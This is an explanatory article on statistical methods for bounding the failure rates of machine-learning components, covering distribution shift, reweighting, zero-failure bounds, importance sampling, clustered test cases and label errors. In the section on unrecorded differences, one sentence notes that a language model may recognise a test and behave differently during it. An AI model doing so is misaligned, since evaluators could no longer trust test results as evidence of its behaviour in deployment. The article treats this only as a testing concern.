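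Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new set slightly higher. After correcting for this bias, they estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

### Later evidence from roads and hospitals

The ImageNet researchers tried to keep everything the same, but components in use often face larger changes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 driving images from clear days and tested them in other conditions. One of them, Faster R-CNN, found 59% of the people in the clear daytime test images but only 39% at night. For buses, the figures were 58% and 25%.

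The night images contained 829 people, so a drop of 20 points is far too large to be sampling error. But these images come from a different dataset, so darkness may not be the only cause. The same detector found 84% of cars in snow and 81% in clear weather, which suggests that the two datasets also differ in other ways. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses day and night images from a single dataset and still reports a sharp drop at night.

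Object detectors also lose substantial accuracy when used in another country, partly because object sizes, sensors and layouts differ, according to the survey *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026). *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) describes a vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input) trained on 200,000 driving samples from China. On 100,000 samples from each of four other regions, the model still described scenes well. Its predictions of driving behaviour transferred less well because they depend on local traffic conventions, so testing only the descriptions would have missed most of the problem.

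Some of the largest changes come from medicine. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used NIH data to set the score above which a classifier reports a finding, then ran both classifiers on images from Stanford and Hanoi. One classifier detected 42% of the images with edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but 0.8% (1 in 121) at Stanford.

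The NIH test set had 484 images with edema. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 61%, but the miss rate at Stanford was 99%. The classifier still ranked the Stanford images well. It gave the image with edema a higher score than the image without in more than 80% of pairs, but almost none of the scores reached the threshold set at the NIH.

The other classifier detected a larger share of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, at Stanford (70%) than at the NIH (50%). Differences in labeling may explain part of these changes, because the NIH labels come from text mining of radiology reports and the external labels come from panels of radiologists.

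*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the chance of ranking a pair of images correctly also fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in some transfers between datasets. By contrast, *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) found that a system that outlines organs for radiotherapy performed only slightly worse on external data. The system's average overlap with the reference outlines was 0.932 on the internal test set and 0.908 for 112 patients at an external hospital.

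Researchers often study changes that they expect to worsen performance, so these results don't show how large the difference is for a typical product. Even a small difference matters for safety claims. An increase of two percentage points in the failure rate would be among the smaller effects here, but it is twenty times a ceiling of 0.1%.

### Can data show that a sample is representative?

A tester can compare the test set with a log of inputs from operation. The log only has to record features such as the time of day, not correct outputs, so it takes less work than a second test. In the day-and-night example, a log of 1,000 signs would contain about 300 at night. A source with 5% night images would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of 7, so the mismatch would be obvious.

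Such a comparison can show that a sample is unrepresentative, but not that it is representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2011 study that found that Twitter users differ from the US population in geography, gender and race, and concluded that they do not represent it. Any one of these differences would have been enough. To show that Twitter users do represent the population, the researchers would have had to show that the two groups match in every relevant characteristic, including those they had no data on. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

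The length of the log limits how rare a kind of scene the comparison can detect. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of scene missing from the test set makes up at most 0.1% of operation, the tester needs 2,995 randomly chosen log entries with no such scene. A test of the detector needs the same number of cases, all without failure, to show with the same confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%.

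Comparing features one at a time can also miss a mismatch in their combinations. Suppose 30% of signs in operation appear at night, 20% appear in rain and 6% appear on rainy nights. The test set has the same shares of night and rain, but no signs on rainy nights. If the detector misses 10% of signs on rainy nights and 0.1% otherwise, the test gives a failure rate of 0.1%, while the rate in operation is 0.69%. The tester could compare combinations instead, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most would have no test images.

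Some differences between test and operating conditions affect failures without appearing in any recorded feature. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that models did much worse on outside data than at the hospital where they had performed well. Performance remained far lower even when the comparison included only one type of ultrasound probe, so probe type, which had seemed a likely cause, did not explain the whole drop. A recorded feature can also mislead if its measurements are noisy, as the ImageNet replication showed. For a language model, the test itself can be an unrecorded difference, because the model may recognise it and behave differently.

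Comparing inputs still helps interpret a gap. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores patients at other hospitals by how much they differ from the patients a model is meant for. Prediction errors increased with this difference, so a poor result at an outside hospital may come partly from patients who would be rare in the model's intended use.

But a difference between inputs does not show whether the failure rate has changed. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly their classifiers' decisions depended on the chest area of each image. This measure changed between hospitals, but whether it rose or fell varied with the finding and the type of network, so they conclude that a change alone does not show whether the decisions have become less reliable. Comparing inputs also cannot detect a change in the correct outputs, such as when radiologists at one hospital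 call a faint shadow pneumonia and those at another do not.

The assumption is easier to defend if the tester can cite how the data were collected. A random sample of recorded operation matches the whole record in both measured and unmeasured features, apart from sampling error, which the bound already includes. The tester then only has to assume that future operation will resemble the recorded period.

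For a new product with no recorded operation, Wiesbrock proposes that engineers write a probability model of the operating conditions and draw test cases from it. In his railway example, they specify how common each kind of track, signal and weather is and how these depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. They should keep dividing these classes until the component probably fails equally often on all inputs within a class. If they succeed, differences in appearance within a class no longer affect the failure rate.

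Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. That is a good reason to build the model, but a bound from such a test applies to the modelled conditions, and its 95% confidence does not account for the chance that the model is wrong. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) treats statistical confidence as only one part of the validity of evidence in a safety argument. A developer who uses the bound in such an argument therefore has to justify the model of operating conditions separately.

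## What can be claimed when the test data and the operating conditions differ?

A test whose mix of inputs differs from the mix in operation still measures how often the component fails on each kind of input. A tester who knows how common each kind is in operation can use these rates to recalculate the overall failure rate. This widens the margin of error, which can become several times wider when there are few failures.

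### Reweighting the results

In the day-and-night example, the detector missed 95 signs in 95,000 day images and 100 in 5,000 night images. The cars will meet 30% of their stop signs at night. Day and night are strata, which are classes of input whose failures the tester counts separately. Weighting each stratum's miss rate by its share of operation gives an estimate of 0.67%, which matches the failure rate on the road.

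Write wⱼ for the share of stratum j in operation, nⱼ for its number of test cases and p̂ⱼ for its observed failure rate. Multiplying a rate by wⱼ multiplies its variance by wⱼ², and the variances of separate strata add. The standard error of the weighted rate is therefore

√(Σ wⱼ² · p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/nⱼ).

The standard error here is 0.060 percentage points, so the normal approximation gives a 95% upper bound of 0.67% + 1.645 × 0.060% = 0.77%, compared with 0.22% without weighting.

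Almost 99% of the variance comes from the 5,000 night images. A representative sample would reach the same precision with only about 18,600 images, which is the effective sample size of this test. The tester finds it by dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by the variance of the weighted rate, where p̂ is now that rate. The same 100,000 results give different bounds for different fleets:

| Night share in operation | Estimated failure probability | 95% upper bound | Effective sample size |
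|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.195% | 0.22% | 100,900 |
| 20% | 0.48% | 0.55% | 29,200 |
| 30% | 0.67% | 0.77% | 18,600 |
| 40% | 0.86% | 0.99% | 13,500 |

A deliberate mismatch between the test data and the operating conditions can also reduce the standard error. The standard error is smallest when the number of images in each stratum is proportional to wⱼ · √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the stratum's true failure rate. For the 30% fleet, that means taking about 65% of the images at night. A test of 100,000 images would then be as precise as a representative sample of about 162,000.

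The normal approximation is reasonable with 95 and 100 misses, but a stratum with only a few misses needs the exact method. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester calculates a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bound for each stratum and takes the weighted average of the two. In the example, the bounds are 0.122% by day and 2.43% at night, which gives a combined bound of 0.81%.

Wiesbrock recommends that the two testers who disagreed about the classifier of cats and dogs reweight their results. If they had weighted them by the German ratio, each would have measured 90.7% on average. Their standard errors would have been 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a representative test of the same size.

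Reweighting does not correct for differences within a stratum, and it requires an accurate share for each stratum. Each extra percentage point of night driving adds 0.019 percentage points to the failure probability, so underestimating the night share by five points uses up the whole margin for sampling error.

If the 30% night share comes from a random log of 1,000 stop signs, it has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Including this error raises the bound from 0.77% to 0.78%. If the developer knows only that the night share is at most 40%, the safe choice is the 0.99% bound in the last row of the table.

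### Tests without failures

Suppose a smaller test, with 950 day images and 50 night images, has no misses. Both observed rates are zero, so the weighted rate and its standard error are also zero. The exact bound for 1,000 images is 0.30%, but it applies only to cars that meet 5% of their signs at night.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve this problem for reactor protection systems, where the mix of emergencies in a test may differ from the mix at the plant. Their method extends the reasoning behind the Clopper–Pearson bound from one unknown rate to several. Let q₁ be the miss rate by day and q₂ the miss rate at night. The tester discards every pair of rates for which a test without misses has a probability below α. The pairs that remain satisfy

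(1 − q₁)⁹⁵⁰ · (1 − q₂)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.05.

The bound is the largest value of 0.7q₁ + 0.3q₂ among these pairs.

A simpler formula follows from the fact that (1 − q)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−nq). Every remaining pair must then also satisfy

950q₁ + 50q₂ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0.

The left-hand side is the number of misses to expect in the test, so the tester has to allow for three expected misses that happened not to occur. If all three belong to the day images, q₁ is 3/950 and the failure probability in operation is 0.22%. If all three belong to the night images, q₂ is 6% and the failure probability is 1.8%. Any division between day and night gives a value in between. The worst case therefore assigns all of them to the stratum with the largest ratio of operating share to test count, and the bound is

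u = ln(1/α) · max(wⱼ/nⱼ).

The 1.8% is slightly conservative. Solving the original problem exactly gives 1.74%.

When the test matches the profile, every ratio equals 1/n and the formula becomes the familiar ln(1/α)/n. Otherwise, this bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of operating share to test share, which is 30%/5% = 6 in the example. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of relevant tests, with only a sixth of the 1,000 images counting. These are the 50 night images and about 117 day images, as many as a representative sample with 50 night images would contain.

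The bound can rise sharply if a rare class is more common in operation than expected. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, one of which has only 6 tests because engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If that estimate is correct, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If the class makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound is 5.1% by the formula and 4.0% by the exact solution.

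Adding tests of rare classes is an easy remedy. If any class's share is wrong by ten percentage points, the bound rises to at most 0.23% with 300 more tests of this one class, and stays at 0.1% with 300 more tests of every class. A claim of one failure per 1,000 demands at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving 50 very rare classes at least five tests each adds no more than 250 to that number, and protects the claim as long as none of those classes makes up more than about 0.1% of demands.

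The formula also helps plan a test for an uncertain profile. To claim a miss rate of at most 0.1% for any night share between 20% and 40%, the tester needs enough day images for an 80% day share and enough night images for a 40% night share. That is 2,397 day images and 1,199 night images, a total 20% higher than for a single known profile.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger replaces the largest ratio with the sum of wⱼ²/nⱼ. It gives a bound of 0.69% for the test with 950 day and 50 night images. A detector that never misses a sign by day and misses 2.5% of signs at night has a failure probability of 0.75% in operation. It has a 28% chance of completing the test without a miss, in which case the 0.69% bound is too low. Bishop and Povyakalo found a much larger error in their example, where Ehrenberger's formula gives 0.21% and the true bound is 4.0%.

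The formula covers only tests without failures. After a failure, the tester can return to computing separate exact bounds for each stratum, but this method is looser. For the test without failures, it gives an upper bound of 2.4% instead of 1.74%.

### Importance sampling

Reweighting by stratum is a special case of importance sampling, which gives each test input its own weight. If Pr(x) is the probability of input x in operation and T(x) its probability in the test, the weight is Pr(x)/T(x), and the estimated failure probability is

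(1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · Pr(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ).

On average, this equals Σ T(x) · F(x) · Pr(x)/T(x). T(x) cancels, which leaves the definition of p. The only condition is that the test can draw every input on which the component might fail. In the day-and-night example, each night image has a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each day image has a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, so the weighted estimate is again 0.67%.

Testing more often in conditions where failures are likely can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a detector fails only in dense fog at night, where it misses a quarter of the signs. Such scenes make up 0.2% of operation, so the failure rate p is 0.05%. A representative test of 10,000 images has about 5 misses, and the standard error of its estimate is 45% of p. If half the images instead come from foggy nights and half from ordinary operation, there are about 1,250 misses, each with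 a weight of 0.004, and the standard error falls to 2.6% of p. A representative test would need almost 3 million images to match this.

This works only if the tester knows where the failures are. Suppose another kind of scene, which everyone considers easy, makes up 5% of operation but only 0.05% of the test, so that each image has a weight of 100. If the detector misses 2% of the signs in these scenes, they contribute 0.1 percentage points to p. A test of 10,000 images contains about five of them. In nine out of ten such tests, the detector misses no signs in them, and the estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low. In the rest, each miss raises the estimate by one percentage point.

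Wrong probabilities cause a more lasting error, because more testing does not correct it. If foggy nights make up 0.4% of operation instead of the assumed 0.2%, the weights are half as large as they should be, so the estimate is half the true failure probability.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) turns such estimates into upper confidence bounds. To prevent large weights, it uses a defensive mixture, which draws a share s of the test from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary operation. T(x) is then at least (1 − s) · Pr(x), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − s). In the fog example, where s is one half, the largest possible weight is 2.

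A weighted failure no longer counts as exactly 1, so the binomial distribution does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues adapt an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds an average using the variance observed in the data. With confidence 1 − α, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V · ln(2/α)/n) + 7W · ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z is the weighted failure rate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. (Their theorem prints the root sign over the last term too, but the proof gives this form.)

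The last term is expensive in small tests. For 1,000 unweighted images without a miss, the formula gives 0.86% at 95% confidence, almost three times the exact bound. For typical results in the fog example, the two methods compare as follows:

| Test images | Representative test, exact bound | Half from foggy nights, Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.105% | 0.226% |
| 100,000 | 0.063% | 0.068% |
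| 1,000,000 | 0.0538% | 0.0521% |

The targeted test estimates p much more precisely, but its upper bound is worse until the test is very large. This is partly because of the formula, but some of the difficulty would remain with any method, because extra images of foggy nights cannot rule out failures in other conditions. About 5,000 of the first 10,000 images come from ordinary operation, and 5,000 images without a miss are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.06% in ordinary scenes.

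Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on simulated control systems. They started with a set of initial conditions that were safe according to a simplified model, and estimated how often a more realistic simulation failed from there. They first chose simulations near the apparent boundary between success and failure, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results between tested points and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. They then drew a simple shape around the predicted failures and sampled more often from inside it.

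In their first example, a car has to brake behind another. They calculated the safe set for a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and tested it with a deceleration of only 3. They estimated from 100 million ordinary simulations that 0.845% of the starting conditions lead to a collision. The gap between the importance-sampling bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the exact binomial bound. The faster rate cannot continue indefinitely, because the runs from ordinary operation keep the variance V above zero and the square-root term eventually dominates.

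The second example is a small drone that has to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, 15% of them aimed at the predicted failures, the bound was 0.0138 at a confidence of 99.9999%. Ordinary sampling with the exact method gave 0.0143, and 100 million ordinary runs put the true value at about 0.0137. The gain is modest because the failures are not very rare and the Gaussian process did not find all of them. The reported bound seems slightly low. Even if every aimed run had failed, the formula would have added about 0.0002 to the estimate, so rounding or chance must partly explain a bound as low as 0.0138.

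According to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, the guarantee holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating distribution is appropriate. In a simulation, engineers choose that distribution and can calculate every weight exactly. Nobody can calculate the probability of a particular street photograph, so testers of image classifiers usually have to work with strata.

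### Inputs outside the tested scope

No weight can help with a kind of input that the test does not include. Kläs and colleagues handle such inputs by assuming that the component always fails on them. The intended scope of their stop-sign detector is public streets in Germany. A car leaves that scope when it crosses into France or when Germany introduces a new design of stop sign. If r is the failure rate within the scope and o is the probability that an input lies outside it, then

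p ≤ r · (1 − o) + o.

Kläs and colleagues set o to 0.0005 in their example. To keep p at or below 0.002, the test must now show that r is at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. With 100,000 images and 99.99% confidence, the exact method then allows 106 misses instead of 149. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.001 would almost certainly pass the original test but has only about a 75% chance of passing the stricter one.

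Assuming certain failure outside the scope may be very pessimistic, since a detector trained in Germany would probably recognise many French stop signs. But Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can representatively test the unlimited variety of inputs found there. The developer can still reduce o by adding a check that detects when the car has left the scope, because the safety target of Kläs and colleagues counts only failures without a warning. A car that detects the border from its location and issues a warning would not fail in this sense.

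The probability o usually rises over time as streets, vehicles and signs change, so a claim based on it expires. If o starts at zero and grows by 0.0005 a year, a detector with a tested bound of 0.001 can support the claim that its failure rate is within the ceiling of 0.002 for about two years. After four years, even a detector that never fails within its scope could not support that claim.

Kläs and colleagues take o from fleet data on vehicle locations and images, the rate at which signs changed in the past, and expert judgement, which they say should be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. A random log alone would have to contain about 18,400 inputs, all within the scope, to show with 99.99% confidence that o is at most 0.0005. The combined claim would then have 99.98% confidence, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

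### Estimating the operational profile

All these methods take the operational profile as given. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate it from operating data or engineers' knowledge, and the estimation methods differ in whether errors in the estimate affect the bound.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate the probability that an input in operation falls there and the probability that the classifier mislabels it. They multiply these two estimates and sum the products over all cells to get the failure probability. They suggest the method could supply the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

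To estimate the cell probabilities, they use kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills. They test the classifier on random points within each cell. If the two estimates for cell i have means aᵢ and bᵢ and variances A and B, their product has the variance

bᵢ² · A + aᵢ² · B + A · B.

The first term makes the bound account for uncertainty about the profile. Zhao and colleagues sum these variances over all cells and compute the upper bound using the normal approximation.

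The method was demonstrated on an artificial problem with two classes of points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops the method further and reports an estimated failure probability of 0.4891% for this problem, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. The classifier's error rate on test data was 1.80%.

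The formula gives a bound this close to the estimate only if the column that Dong and colleagues label as variance contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be 0.88%. The calculation also treats errors in different cells as independent, but each hill in the density estimate is about 50 cells wide, so neighbouring cells are overestimated or underestimated together. If errors are fully shared across a block of 50 × 50 cells, the standard error is 50 times larger than the independence assumption implies.

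The gap between 0.49% and the test error of 1.80% is a separate problem. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its label. But most cells may contain no data, and the method treats the classifier's majority answer in each of these cells as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Both papers exclude this case by assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell.

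Zhao and colleagues also assume that the available data come from the operational profile, but they note that this may be false because developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training. If so, the method estimates the profile of the training data instead, and the variance formula does not reflect the difference.

Images have far too many dimensions for such a grid. For handwritten digits and small photographs, Dong and colleagues first compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in this smaller space, and evaluate only a random sample of regions. They assume here that uncertainty about the profile is negligible compared with the uncertainty from sampling regions. An error in the estimated profile therefore changes the result without widening the margin.

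Wiesbrock's probability model of operating conditions uses information from engineers instead of a sample. Such a model normally needs a table for each condition, listing its probabilities under every combination of the conditions that influence it. Adding one new value can change many tables. Wiesbrock avoids these tables by asking engineers only for overall frequencies and for functions that describe dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. A developer can also use the model to weight existing test results.

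The dependencies between conditions are the hardest part to get right, and they matter as much as the frequencies. In the earlier example, the detector fails mostly on rainy nights. If a tester knew only that 30% of signs appear at night and 20% in rain, rainy nights could account for anywhere from 0% to 20% of signs, and the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%. If engineers wrongly treat night and rain as independent, the resulting bound does not allow for that error.

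Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night. During operation, their method updates its estimates of the profile (how often each situation occurs) and of the component's failure rate in each situation. If the system assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 failures in the first and 0.2 in the second. The method is Bayesian, so its results need not have the stated coverage.

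In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set. They then applied the method to an object detector, using a public collection of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. It found about the same share on clear days and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people barely affect the overall rate, so breaking the results down by condition helps in deciding where to test next.

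Combining the situations gave the same overall estimate as pooling all the data, because Herd and colleagues took the situation frequencies from the same images. The experiment therefore does not test how the method handles a change of profile. However, the combined estimate had 21 times as much "uncertainty", their measure of how little evidence supports a belief. By that measure, the 24,650 people provide only as much evidence as about 1,150 would, which raises a 95% upper bound on the miss rate from 35.2% to 37.0%.

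For a representative sample of independent cases, the binomial distribution is correct even if the failure rate varies between situations. Herd and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. Adding the variance from the estimated frequencies to the variance from the estimated failure rates gives almost exactly the binomial variance, so the extra width comes mainly from their rule for combining beliefs. The extra width also does not protect against a different profile. A fleet that encountered half its pedestrians on clear days and half on rainy nights would miss about 38.5% of them, which is above both bounds.

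Errors in recognising the situation also weaken the results. When Herd and colleagues assigned some clear-day observations to foggy dawns, the detector appeared better in fog than it was, and even a few such errors had a visible effect because there were only 22 real observations. The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never gives less weight to old data, so it can be overconfident if performance changes over time. Its overall estimate includes only the situations engineers defined in advance, so a developer using it for a safety claim would need to add an out-of-scope term, like that of Kläs and colleagues, for all other situations.

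## What happens if test cases are related, labels are wrong or the test set is reused?

A test set with the right mix of inputs meets the first of the five conditions in IEC 61508. The second requires independent test runs, and the third requires a mechanism that recognises every failure. For a learned component, both depend on how people collected and labelled the data. The binomial calculation also assumes that the developer did not use the test data to build or choose the component.

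### Frames from the same clip

Suppose a tester takes 200 short clips at random from a fleet's recordings and uses 50 frames from each, or 10,000 frames in all. Because neighbouring frames resemble each other, a second miss in the same clip adds little information. Similarly, Anthropic points out that in reading tests for language models, several questions about one passage give less information than the same number about different passages.

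Statisticians measure this resemblance by ρ, the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same clip. It is 0 if frames fail independently and 1 if all the frames in a clip fail or succeed together. The variance of the number of misses in a clip of m frames is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). The total is

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

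The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the frames were independent. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 10,000 frames give an estimate about as precise as 930 independent ones would.

The observed failure rate is still right on average, but it is less precise. If the detector misses 50 of the 10,000 frames, the exact 95% upper bound for independent frames is 0.63%. With the same miss rate and an effective sample size of 930 frames, the bound is about 1.1%. Longer clips hardly help, because the effective sample size of 200 clips cannot exceed 200/ρ = 1,000 frames. Adding another 200 clips would double the effective sample size.

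If the detector misses nothing, the bound depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 2,899 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 926 | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.49% |

A test without misses gives no estimate of ρ, because all 10,000 scores are the same. The tester has to borrow a value from an earlier version or a similar detector, which makes the result a heuristic. The design effect also describes only the variance of the number of misses, while the chance of seeing none depends on how misses are spread over the clips. With ρ = 0.2, the true bound can be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.30%. It is highest if most clips cause no misses and the rest cause them in about a fifth of their frames. The 0.32% in the table is above this range, so it is safe if the borrowed ρ is right.

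The last row needs no value for ρ because the tester treats each clip as one case and counts it as a failure if the detector misses the sign in any frame. The miss rate per frame cannot be higher than the share of clips with a miss, so the exact bound for 200 clips also holds for frames. To claim a miss rate per frame of at most 0.1%, the tester then needs 2,995 clips.

### Clustered standard errors

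When a test does produce failures, the tester can estimate the effect of clustering from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Let k be the number of misses in a clip and m its number of frames. Apart from a negligible correction, the standard error is

(1/n) · √(Σ (k − m · p̂)²),

where the sum runs over the clips. If 50 misses fall in 50 different clips, this gives 0.06 percentage points, close to the 0.07 for independent frames. If two clips have 25 misses each, it gives 0.35 points.

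Miller calculated the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error for three language-model tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages. The squared ratio is the design effect, which gives the effective sample sizes in the last column:

| Test | Questions | Passages or problems | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
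|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H is the most informative of the three, although DROP has almost three times as many questions.

Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Asking every question ten times then reduces uncertainty only as much as asking 2.5 times as many questions once each. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, argues that the statistics have long been available but evaluators lacked a standard tool for applying them. It cites the threefold increase for repeated answers, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage.

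The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. In the example of two bad clips, almost all of the standard error comes from those two clips, and another sample of 200 could easily contain no bad clips or five. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with clustered questions and found that the ordinary and clustered normal-approximation intervals both fell short of their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached it. Their simulation was demanding, with an average ρ of about 0.6, and it drew its data from the same distributions that the Bayesian model used as its prior. The clustered method also has a simpler defect that matters more for safety tests. It gives a standard error of zero when a test has no failures, as the Wald bound does.

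### Successive images in Pai's example

The limit of 10% missed images that Pai set for "No Entry" signs also depends on misses being independent. The aircraft system confirms a sign after 6 detections in 12 successive images, and it is allowed to leave at most 0.02% of signs unconfirmed. If misses are independent, a network that misses 10% of images leaves only 0.005% of signs unconfirmed.

A requirement for single images that is derived by assuming independence ensures the target is met only if the images are independent, and successive images are not. Pai argues that the assumption is harmless when used only to set a requirement, because the requirement meets the target "by construction" and testers will check it on real image sequences. But suppose the network misses 10% of images with ρ = 0.2, and its miss rate varies from sign to sign according to a beta distribution. It then leaves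 2.6% of signs unconfirmed, 130 times the permitted share. If it instead misses every image of one sign in ten and no others, it still meets the requirement for single images but leaves 10% of signs unconfirmed.

Pai also keeps the 0.02% target as a separate requirement, which a tester can check directly by treating each approach to a sign as one case. Showing that the target is met at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

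### Conservative Bayesian inference for correlated tests

An assessor may suspect that test results are correlated without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case with a model that has two unknowns, the failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. The runs are independent if λ equals p, but if λ is larger, failures come in bursts that last 1/(1 − λ) runs on average.

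A test is more likely to finish without a failure when failures come in bursts. A system with p = 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 independent runs without a failure. The chance rises to 22% with λ = 0.5 and 74% with λ = 0.9, because the same average number of failures falls into fewer bursts.

In the conservative version, the assessor states a confidence that the system meets a strict engineering goal and a confidence that the runs are positively correlated. The calculation uses the worst prior consistent with both. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Successful runs raise confidence in this claim at first, but after enough of them, further successes lower it.

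This happens because the worst prior includes a system with perfectly correlated runs, which all have the same outcome as the first. If its failure probability is just above 1 in 10,000, it still has a 99.99% chance of never failing, however long the test. The comparison is with a system that exactly meets the goal and whose failures are independent, which has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million runs. A very long record without failures therefore favours the pessimistic explanation that the runs are correlated. Salako and Zhao give practical examples of how this could occur, such as a test generator that produces only easy inputs or a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

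Confidence does not collapse if the system may be free of faults, since such a system also never fails. But confidence cannot exceed about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior confidence that there are no faults and φ is the prior confidence in a positive correlation. With θ = 70% and φ = 10%, the limit is 87.5%. Reaching 95% with the same θ requires φ below 3.7%. Salako and Zhao consider a fault-free system a realistic possibility for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning.

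A few failures can help, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation between test results. Confidence can then eventually approach 100%, although each failure greatly lengthens the test. Salako and Zhao conclude in a companion paper on tests without failures, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

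The worst prior is very pessimistic for an image classifier that keeps no memory between inputs. A tester has good reasons to set φ close to zero when drawing every image separately from a random log, but not when counting successive miles of one test drive.

### Wrong labels

The tester compares each output with a label, which is usually a person's judgement of the correct output. A wrong label can lead the tester to count a correct output as a failure, or to miss a failure because the component made the same mistake as the person.

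Suppose a developer claims that a component's failure probability is at most 0.2%, but 0.5% of the test labels are wrong. A test of 100,000 images contains 500 wrong labels, while a component with a failure probability of 0.2% fails only about 200 times. The wrong labels can make a component with a true failure rate of 0.1% appear to have a rate of 0.6%, if it gives the right output on every mislabelled image. They can also make a component with a true rate of 0.5% appear perfect, if its errors exactly match the labelling errors.

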